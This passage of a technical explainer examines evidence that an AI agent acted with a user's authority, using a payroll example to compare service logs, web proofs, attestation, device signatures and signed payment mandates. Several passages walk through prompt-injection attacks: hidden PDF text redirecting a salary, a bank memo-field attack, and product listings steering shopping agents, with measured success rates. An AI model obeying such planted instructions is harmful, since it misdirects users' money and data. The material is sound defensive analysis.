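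2. The next agent takes that output as its input. Checking this agent shows that it processed the input correctly, but the input may be wrong.
3. The same applies to every agent after it.

In a chain of five agents where nobody can check the third, Alice can trace only the first two agents' outputs back to her request. Making the fourth and fifth more secure doesn't help. Zhou suggests a human review, a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a second run of the same step at the point where the chain breaks. The TEE would have to cover the third agent, since the theorem holds even with perfect evidence about the later ones.

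Similar reasoning applies to authority. Once an MCP server in the middle of the chain switches to a service account, as in the second-hop problem described earlier, later agents can't prove that the request began with Alice.

Running the model again is weaker evidence than attestation. If an agent's output passes *n* randomly chosen checks, Zhou gives this upper limit on the share ε of requests for which it would fail:

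ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 50 checks and α at 1%, ε could still be about 9%. A substituted model that misbehaves on one request in 1,000 would pass all 50 checks about 95% of the time. If that one request was the call for Alice's record, the test would probably miss it.

The method also works poorly for models that answer differently each time. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated outputs scored 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For prose, Zhou sets the passing score at 0.10, but outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average. This measure alone could let the wrong model pass, so Zhou adds three other similarity measures.

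### The systems against the five claims

The table below applies the claims to the call for Alice's payroll record. "Partly" means the evidence is relevant to the claim but does not establish it.

| System | What the evidence identifies | Issuance | Possession | Use | Exclusivity | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Platform, agent, model, policy, request and result | No | No | No; the log covers the call but not the credential | Partly; agents can reach tools only through the policy check | Partly; a policy can require the user's permission |
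| AgenTEE | The software in each component, for its owner | No | Partly; a provider can tell which software received the provider's own credential | No | No | No |
| Proof-of-guardrail | Safety filter, question and reply | No | No | No | No | No |
| AttestMCP | Tool server and its permitted capabilities | No | No | No | No | Partly; the client asks before data passes between servers |
| Metere's server admission | Tool server and the sensitivity of data it may handle | No | No | No | No | No |
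| Messous's draft token | Model, training data, policies and possibly an owner | Partly; it can name an owner but doesn't prove delegation | No | No | No | No |
| Zhou's certificates | Model, tools and whoever authorised the agent | Partly; the chain leads to a person or organisation, who may not be Alice | No | No | No | No |

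## Evidence from the service that was called

The payroll service receives the credential, so an auditor could start with the service's records. If the service won't share them, the company may still be able to prove what the service's server sent with a web proof, a cryptographic record of a web exchange that outsiders can check.

### How a user's identity reaches an AWS log

Suppose the payroll data is in an AWS database. The tool runtime reaches it through a role, an AWS identity with set permissions that software can take on temporarily. If the runtime uses the same role for every user, the log identifies only the role, and AWS acknowledges that finding the user behind a request then takes extra work.

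AWS's remedy is trusted identity propagation, which attaches the user's identity to the role's temporary session. Based on AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* and AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, Alice's call could go like this:

1. Alice signs in to the assistant.
2. The runtime presents evidence of her sign-in to IAM Identity Center, where AWS keeps a reference to the company's employees. It receives a token that includes a statement of her user ID.
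3. The runtime asks AWS for a session in its role and passes on this statement. AWS returns temporary credentials for a session that carries Alice's ID.
4. The runtime sends its query with those credentials. The database service looks up Alice's groups and allows the query if she has the necessary permissions.
5. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the role and puts Alice's ID in a field called `onBehalfOf`.

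The last two steps depend on the service. AWS explains that some services ignore the user's ID and authorize requests using only the role's permissions, and that not every service fills in the `onBehalfOf` field. An auditor could therefore find Alice's ID beside a query that read everyone's pay using the role's permissions. The session's credentials would give more access than Alice has, so the issuance claim would fail, as it did for the engineer in Okta's test.

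Applications used to need separate sessions for services that authorize by user and services that only log the user. AWS (2024) replaced these with one kind of session. This is simpler for developers, but the auditor now has to look up how each service authorizes requests.

The evidence is strongest when the service enforces the user's own permissions. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker notebooks now support trusted identity propagation* (2026) describes a data-analysis tool in which each user sees only the tables, columns and rows their permissions allow, and CloudTrail records who accessed the data. If payroll worked this way, Alice's session could read her own row, but a prompt injection that requested Bob's would fail.

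### The November 2026 extension

AWS extended the feature in November 2026 so that a company's own login server can supply the user's identity, along with other details. The log entry that Steele published, from the coding-agent demonstration described earlier, used this extension. Adapted to Alice's call and shortened, an entry might look like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
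  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111111111111:assumed-role/payroll-reader/alice",
  "onBehalfOf": {
    "subject": "alice",
    "subjectType": "user",
    "issuer": "login.company.example"
  },
  "transactionContext": {
    "IdentityProvider": {
      "agent": "hr-assistant",
      "agent_session": "T-4f81"
    }
  }
}
```

The log entry identifies the role, the user, the agent and the conversation. But AWS can directly confirm only the role and that a token from this issuer contained the other values. A company that runs its own login server could therefore put Alice's name in the log without her involvement.

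AWS also records users and agents separately in a service that lets agents operate ordinary business software through a virtual desktop. According to the Korean news report *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026), the agent works with the employee's existing identity and permissions, but the company's identity service authenticates the two separately. The desktop service can also take a screenshot just before each action and compile the screenshots into a video. A screenshot might show which account the agent had logged in to, which could help with payroll software that has no interface for agents. But the company chooses where the video is stored, so an auditor would want to know who could have replaced it.

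### Who can read, alter or verify the log

CloudTrail delivers log files to storage that the customer controls. The customer can read them and give copies to an auditor, but an administrator with enough access can delete or replace them. To make such changes detectable, the customer can turn on integrity checks. AWS then signs a file each hour that lists the hashes of the log files it has delivered and includes the signature of the previous signed file. An auditor with AWS's public key can use these signed files to find log files that someone has changed or removed. The checks don't protect against tampering by AWS, which writes the log and holds the signing key.

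The auditor is still better off with this entry than with Omega's provenance records, which come from the platform that runs the agents. AWS wrote the entry and has no obvious reason to conceal which role the company's runtime used. An outside payroll vendor's log has a similar advantage. But if the company runs payroll and keeps the log on its own servers, the auditor is again relying on the company's own account.

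A service log directly supports the claims that the credentials were used and that whoever sent the request possessed them. The auditor needs other evidence for issuance and approval.

### Why a saved TLS connection proves nothing to others

Some vendors won't give an auditor their logs, and the company may want to prove what happened without asking them. It could save everything that passed between its runtime and the payroll service, but the auditor would have no reason to trust the recording.

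During the TLS handshake, payroll signs data with the private key for its certificate, which lets the runtime verify that it has reached payroll.example. After that, both ends protect their messages with shared keys. The runtime can therefore write a reply itself, encrypt it and add a valid authentication code. It could change the salary in the saved reply, and the result would pass every check an outsider could make.

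*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) describes this as a problem of provenance, because users can read their data over TLS but can't prove to others which website it came from. Payroll could solve this by signing each reply with a long-term key, but it would have to change its system. DECO requires no server changes or trusted hardware. One of its applications lets people support a claim of price discrimination against a website with verifiable evidence.

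### How a web proof works

A web proof prevents the forgery by dividing the client's side of the connection between two parties. In TLSNotary, an established system for this, the second party is a notary. For Alice's call, the company's runtime would be the client:

1. The runtime connects to payroll, and the notary takes part in the handshake. Each of them gets only part of the secrets that a TLS client normally has. Payroll sees an ordinary connection.
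2. The runtime writes its request, including Alice's token. The runtime and the notary encrypt it through multi-party computation, a technique that lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The notary doesn't learn the token.
3. Payroll returns an encrypted reply. The runtime commits to the exchange by producing hashes that fix its contents without revealing them. Until it has done this, the runtime can't make a reply of its own that would pass as payroll's.
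4. The notary signs the commitment. Only the runtime can read the exchange.
5. The runtime gives the auditor the signed commitment and reveals selected parts of the exchange, such as the web address, the employee number and the reply's status. It can hide the token and Alice's salary.
6. The auditor checks the notary's signature and payroll's certificate, and confirms that the revealed parts match the commitment.

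The runtime can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the proof could show that Alice's pay is above a certain figure.

The notary's independence matters because a company that ran the notary would have both parts of the secrets and could forge replies, just as it could with ordinary TLS. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes an alternative in which the verifier joins the connection directly. The auditor of Alice's call would then not need to trust a notary, but would have to take part in each call as it happened.

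### Linking the hidden token to Alice

With the token hidden, the auditor can tell that payroll returned Alice's record to someone whose credential it accepted, but not whether that credential was Alice's or the service account's key, because the visible text would be the same. Alice's name appears in the record because it is her pay record, whichever account requested it.

The simplest solution for the five-minute token in Alice's protocol is to reveal it once it has expired. The auditor can then check the authorization server's signature and read the subject, actor and permissions. The expiry time is also the latest moment at which payroll should have accepted the token.

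If the company needs to provide the proof sooner, it can hide only the token's signature. A signed token usually consists of a header, the fields and the signature, separated by dots. Nobody can use the token without its signature, so the company can safely reveal the rest, except any private details in the fields. The auditor then has to trust that payroll checked the signature before sending the record.

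An API key or login cookie may be valid for months and may be a random string with no name in it. If payroll has a "current user" page that returns the name of the account a credential belongs to, the company can use that. The runtime makes two requests over notarized connections, one for this page and one for the record, and hides the credential in both. The first reply contains "alice", and the second contains her pay.

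The company also has to prove that both requests had the same credential. Otherwise it could use Alice's key for the current-user page and the service account's key for the record. Suppose the runtime committed to the two hidden credentials as *c*₁ and *c*₂, with a fresh random value in each hash so that nobody can guess what is inside. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that there are values *t*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ for which:

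*c*₁ = Hash(*t* ‖ *r*₁) and *c*₂ = Hash(*t* ‖ *r*₂)

The auditor learns that both requests contained the same *t* and, from payroll's reply, that *t* belongs to Alice's account, but does not learn *t* itself.

This works only if the hidden part of each request contains nothing but the credential. An ordinary web request has one header per line, so a hidden part that contains a line break could include a second header. If the service has an impersonation feature like Kubernetes's, that header could contain Alice's name, and the current-user page might return "alice" for a request from a service account. The company should reveal every other header and prove that the hidden part has no line breaks.

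Even a correct proof of this kind shows only which account the payroll service linked to the credential. If Alice had given the assistant her password, the login cookie would pass the same test. The auditor would need separate evidence that an authority had issued the credential for the assistant to use.

### VET: proofs for each step of an agent's work

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies web proofs to agents. The host, meaning whoever runs the agent's software, could replace the model, alter its replies or write messages in its name. VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, lets outsiders check an agent's outputs without trusting the host.

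An agent in VET has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its language model and tools. For each one, the document specifies how to check a proof. For a model or tool reached over the web, it also gives the address, along with hashes of the code that writes requests and interprets replies. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity. As the agent works, the host collects a proof for every step, and a verifier checks each proof against the document.

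The proofs can be of different kinds. In a TEE proxy, for example, attested code forwards the request and vouches for the reply. The proxy reads everything it forwards, including any credential, whereas a TLSNotary notary does not. Grigor and colleagues prove that a trace built from sound proofs is itself sound, but only against attackers that every one of those proofs can withstand:

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool *n*)

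Adv is the set of attackers that a proof method resists. An attacker who can break the TEE behind one tool can therefore falsify that tool's part of the trace, however strong the web proof for the model is.

Grigor and colleagues' demonstration, VeriTrade, is a trading agent that gets prices from CoinGecko and predictions from Polymarket. It fetches both through a TEE proxy, since this information is public. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade, a web proof authenticates its reply, and the agent trades on the exchange CoW Swap. Over 20 runs, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy. The team chose web proofs for the model's replies, despite the slower speed, to keep the prompts and API key secret.

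VeriTrade's web proof shows that Anthropic's server returned a certain reply, but not whose API key the request used. This hardly matters for a trading decision, because another customer's key would give access to the same model, but with a payroll service the key determines whose records the runtime can read. The sample identity document has no field for a user or a credential, so Alice's company would itself have to add the link to her account.

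The speed tests compared direct requests with both kinds of proof. Each figure is the average time for one message, in seconds.

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
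| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The paper describes web proofs as typically less than three times slower than direct requests. That holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models were more than three times slower, and the smallest model was almost eight times slower. The time grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each message, and the work depends on how much text passes through the connection.

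A request for a payroll record is short and doesn't grow, so the first-message figures are the better guide. Based on them, the request would probably take an extra 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, on top of about 1.5 seconds to set up the first connection. Alice might not notice this in a reply that already takes several seconds, but a runtime that makes thousands of small requests would slow down considerably. The public notary in the tests also limited each session to 4 kilobytes sent and 16 received, which is enough for one record but not for a month-end report.

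Grigor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can forge proofs. They suggest dividing the notary's role among several organisations or running it in a TEE, which made a session of 32 messages 12% slower. The system also doesn't ensure that a proof is recent, so a host could present an old one as new. A host can also suppress unfavourable results, for example by asking the model for ten trading decisions and publishing the proof of only one.

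### Logs, web proofs and runtime attestation compared

The last of those weaknesses also prevents web proofs from establishing the exclusivity claim. As with a token, a valid proof of one request does not rule out a second request under the service account, which the runtime could send over an ordinary connection without the notary.

| Evidence | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost | Coverage of exclusivity |
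|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll's log | Payroll, whoever stored the log, and the authorization server | Little for each call, but payroll has to share its records | Requests to payroll under any account, if the log is complete |
| Web proof | Payroll, a notary independent of the company, and the authorization server | About a second for each short request, and someone to run the notary | None beyond the call it covers |
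| Attested runtime with a bound token | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the server, the authorization server, and the auditor's own reading of the code | A server with a TEE, and a review of the source code | Potentially every service, if the code controls all outgoing requests and secrets |

To check exclusivity in payroll's log, the auditor would ask for every request the company made around the time of Alice's call, under any account. If her token's request is the only one, the runtime took nothing else from payroll in that period, though it might have had an older reply cached. If the service account was running month-end reports at the same time, the auditor can't tell whether one of its requests was for the assistant. Giving the reports and the assistant's runtime separate accounts would make the log much easier to interpret.

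The auditor also has to know what the log leaves out. By default, CloudTrail doesn't record file reads from AWS storage, so the runtime could read a salary spreadsheet without leaving an entry. AWS also notes that if software in one AWS account asks to take on a role in another account and AWS refuses, the refusal doesn't appear in the second account's log. A refused request contributes nothing to the answer, so this omission doesn't weaken the exclusivity claim, but it could hide an attempt by the runtime to get wider access.

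An attested runtime is better evidence when an answer could draw on many services, because the auditor can't collect complete logs from all of them. But if someone steals the runtime's key, its receipts can't be trusted, while payroll's log and a web proof would still show which credential payroll accepted. An auditor who can get both payroll's log and the runtime's attestation should therefore use the log for the use claim and the attested code for exclusivity. A web proof is the best substitute for the log when an outside vendor runs payroll and won't release its records.

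## Whether the user approved the action

The claim that Alice approved this particular action can be false even when everything else is correct. Suppose the company now lets its assistant change employees' bank details as well as read their pay, so Alice's five-minute token includes both permissions. She asks the assistant to summarise a PDF about pension options that someone emailed her. The last page contains an instruction in white text, which she can't see but the model can read, to change the account that receives her salary.

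The model writes a tool call with the attacker's account number. The runtime attaches Alice's token, signs a valid proof and sends the request, and the payroll service makes the change. Alice gets a good summary, but her December salary goes to the attacker's account.

An auditor would find nothing wrong with the credentials. The attested runtime used only Alice's valid token, so the claims of issuance, possession, use and exclusivity are all true, even though she never wanted the action.

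In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to agent identity standards, describes a similar case in which a PDF leads an agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Kale calls this a confused deputy problem. It is harder to fix than the one at Tymshare because the runtime used the right person's authority. Alice's own token permits the change, so taking away the service account wouldn't help.

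### Why attesting the code doesn't settle it

Let *f* be the measured software, including the model, and *q* Alice's request:

- *f*(*q*, clean document) = a summary
- *f*(*q*, document with hidden instructions) = a summary and a new bank account

The measurement is the same in both cases. The attestation could also include a hash of the document, so that an auditor could later confirm which PDF the assistant had read and find the white text. But when the request arrives, payroll can't tell from a hash whether Alice wanted the change. A proof-of-guardrail would show only that a safety filter had run, and filters miss some attacks.

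The Confidential Computing Summit's *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk in favour of hardware attestation, is inconsistent about whether attestation stops prompt injection. It cites an attack on the bank Bunq's AI agent, in which an attacker sent €0.01 with instructions for the agent in the memo field. One slide claims that an attested and sealed path for the agent's data would make this attack impossible. But the memo was part of a real transfer, so a sealed path would have delivered the attacker's words intact. An appendix acknowledges that attestation doesn't stop prompt injection, and recommends enforcing a fixed policy inside the TEE.

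Attestation can show that such a policy is in place. For example, the measured code might refuse to change bank details in any session where the assistant has read an outside document. This rule would have stopped the PDF attack, but it would also stop Alice from updating her bank details after the assistant had read a letter from her new bank.

### A signature from the user's device

Kale recommends splitting high-impact actions into two steps, in which the agent drafts a change and a separate tool commits it. Human approval is optional in this design. Without it, a prompt injection might lead the agent to call both tools. With a signature from Alice's phone, the change of account could go like this:

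1. The runtime sends payroll the new account number, and payroll saves the change as a draft.
2. Payroll sends Alice's phone the full details of the change, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The phone shows her the details. If she approves with her fingerprint, a private key on the phone signs exactly those details and the nonce.
4. Payroll checks the signature against the public key that Alice registered earlier, and makes the change once.

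The runtime never has this key, so it can't approve its own request. Alice would see a bank account she had never mentioned and could refuse. The signature would also be good evidence against the company, unless the company controls registration and could enrol its own key under her name.

*Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and that another company, Proof, is developing signed authorization. *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the biometrics company iProov has proposed a protocol that ties an action to a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved it. With that protocol, an auditor would rely on the provider's word as well as on a signature.

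Kale also suggests a check that takes no effort from the user. The company's software, rather than the model, signs a digest that combines a hash of the user's request with the operation the request calls for, and the tool rejects any other operation. "Summarise this PDF" doesn't call for a change of bank account, so the tool would block the attack. But the digest is the company's statement of what Alice asked for. Kale's sample format also has a field for the operation but none for its arguments, so if Alice had asked to change her account, the digest wouldn't show that the agent had used the wrong number.

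### Signed payment mandates

Payments have the most developed system for recording approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how they pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The shopping agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
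2. The agent passes the order and payment details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code with no language model.
3. The user checks the details and approves them. Both resulting mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order.
4. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate. The provider of the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate before releasing a credential for the purchase.

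If the merchant later changes the price, the hash no longer matches. In a dispute, an investigator can compare the mandates with signed receipts from the merchant and the payment processor. UCP, a shopping protocol, can carry these mandates as evidence of consent that someone may need to verify months later.

AP2 lets verifiers accept a mandate signed by either the user or an agent provider they trust. If the provider signed it, an auditor would have to trust that the provider asked the user.

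In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how the parties express and share a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and merchants can check independently.

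AP2 covers purchases, so it wouldn't apply to Alice's bank details, but the FIDO Alliance's other work might. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, on how users delegate to agents. One of its subjects is "verifiable user instructions", which would let people authorize agents through phishing-resistant methods so that the agents perform only approved actions. Phishing resistance protects users from fake websites, but they could still misunderstand the action they are approving in a genuine prompt. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development.

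### Permission for one task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that OAuth permissions usually cover a type of action, such as making transfers, but not the amount or the recipient. Its system, PAuth, treats the user's signed description of a task as permission for exactly the calls the task requires.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

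1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Deterministic software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, known as a slice. In simplified form:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(user, Citi, balance / 4)
```

3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and where it came from.
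4. The agent requests a transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300.
5. Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

The agent can't alter the task or forge the balance, because it has neither the user's key nor Citi's. If payroll used PAuth, Alice's request for a summary would not imply any call to payroll, so payroll would ask her before changing her account.

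The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 deliberately wrong calls. The wrong calls changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't need, or skipped conditions. When the task descriptions were complete, PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without asking the user. When some descriptions were less complete, it authorized 71 and asked the user's permission for the other 29. It blocked all 634 wrong calls by showing the user a dialog, so the protection depends on the user saying no.

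PAuth still reduces the number of prompts considerably. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user confirming each call would also have to check intermediate values. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model.

A disadvantage is that each service has to run its own language model and receive the full text of the task. If Alice asked the assistant to check her sick pay and email her doctor, the payroll service would also receive the instruction to email her doctor.

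### What the user saw and what the signature covers

A signature shows that a key signed some data, but not that the screen displayed the same data. If the runtime wrote the text for Alice's phone, it could make the phone display "confirm your pension summary" while signing a change of account. Payroll should provide the details itself, and the phone should generate the display from the data it is about to sign. An ordinary passkey prompt is not enough because it identifies the website but not the action.

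AP2 has the same weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and treats accurate display by the Trusted Surface as a requirement that can fail. Attestation could help by showing which code produced the display.

Even an accurate display can lead to a bad approval if someone has manipulated the agent's choice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) finds that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested three attacks that use text in a merchant's product listings:

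| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment details | 90% |
| The order doesn't match what the user saw | 56% |
| A claim about stock or a product's lineage leads the agent to choose a more expensive item | 73.3% |

These rates are for the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The third attack also worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but it almost always failed on a model from another company. The attack contains no instruction for a model to reject, and the order matches the listing. Louck and colleagues' defence blocked the first two attacks, but for the third it can only flag spending that the user hasn't authorized and request confirmation.

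With PAuth, the user signs ordinary language, but the service enforces a translation of it. Two of the researchers checked the translations for all 100 tasks and found no errors, although they acknowledge that the tasks were mostly unambiguous. Real requests often refer to other documents, such as "pay the attached invoice". PAuth lets the agent replace the reference with the actual account number and highlight it for the user to confirm. An agent compromised by prompt injection could insert the attacker's number instead, and the user would have to notice. The 634 wrong calls didn't include this attack.

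### Approval out of habit

A fingerprint check shows that the user was present when the action was approved. Neither the check nor the signature shows whether the user read the details before approving.

Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a stream of tool calls, so they turn on automatic approval. They don't measure this, but it is a good reason to limit how often an agent requests approval. PAuth prompts the user less often, though it assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before signing. Users could also easily approve its dialogs by mistake, since someone who expects to pay about $300 might not object to $301.

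Kale suggests starting with payments, password resets, grants of access and changes to email addresses. Prompts for these would be rare enough that Alice might read them.

### Actions nobody could list in advance

Users can't always specify every action at the start of a task. PAuth handles this well when a rule determines the missing value. In one test, the user asked the agent to refund $10 that a friend had just sent. The task didn't include the friend's account number, but the slice allowed a payment only to the sender of the matching transaction, as recorded in the bank's signed reply.

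If Alice asks the assistant to "sort out whatever is wrong with my pay", it has to judge whether the right action is a corrected tax code, a message to the payroll team, a new bank account or something else. No service can derive a rule from that request, so PAuth would fall back on asking her. A device signature suits such tasks better because Alice can approve each important action once the assistant has chosen it.

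### Agents that run while the user is away

Neither method can get Alice's approval while she is asleep. AP2 therefore lets the user approve limits in advance through "open mandates". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent must state how it understands the task, and the user confirms by authenticating. AP2 ties the open mandates to the agent's key. An unsure merchant can require the user to return and confirm.

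The price limit is easy to check, but the requirement "close to the main stage" is not. Aviv and colleagues point out that limits can be enforced and still not express what the user meant. The limits may also be missing. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present sets no limits in its mandates, though the one for absent users sets a price range and a list of permitted payees.

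The company could keep the agent's key in a TEE, as it does with the runtime's key. An auditor would then know which code had chosen the tickets, but a false claim that cheaper seats had sold out could still lead that code to spend $990.

### Does responsibility follow the grant?

One position is that delegated authority is enough. Alice gave the assistant permission to act for her within limits, and she can withdraw it, so she is responsible for what the assistant does within those limits. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, says that OAuth has already proved that delegated, limited and revocable authorization can work across the internet. Shikiar doesn't argue that individual approvals are unnecessary, but his point about OAuth is the strongest practical support for relying on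 Alice's original permission. Sharma and colleagues compare their design to an escrow company, which carries out many steps of a house purchase under one signed contract. The comparison supports a single approval for many actions, but only if the contract specifies them closely.

The other position is that consequential actions need separate evidence. Nate Soffio of Prove Identity, a company on FIDO's board, says in the FIDO Alliance announcement that trust "can't be built on one-time checks at delegation" and that every transaction needs a verifiable record leading back to a real person. Prove sells identity verification and would benefit from such a requirement, but the PDF attack shows why one might be needed.

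The two positions partly address different questions. A contract can make Alice bear the loss for anything done with her token, but that doesn't mean she approved the new account. Holding her responsible would also give the company less reason to restrict the token or protect the assistant from hidden instructions, and she can't do either herself.

The grant is enough for reading her own pay, where a mistaken call does little harm. Payroll should require her signature for every change of bank account, because people rarely change accounts and a misdirected salary can be hard to recover. If she also had to sign every time she looked up her pay, she would soon be approving requests without reading them.
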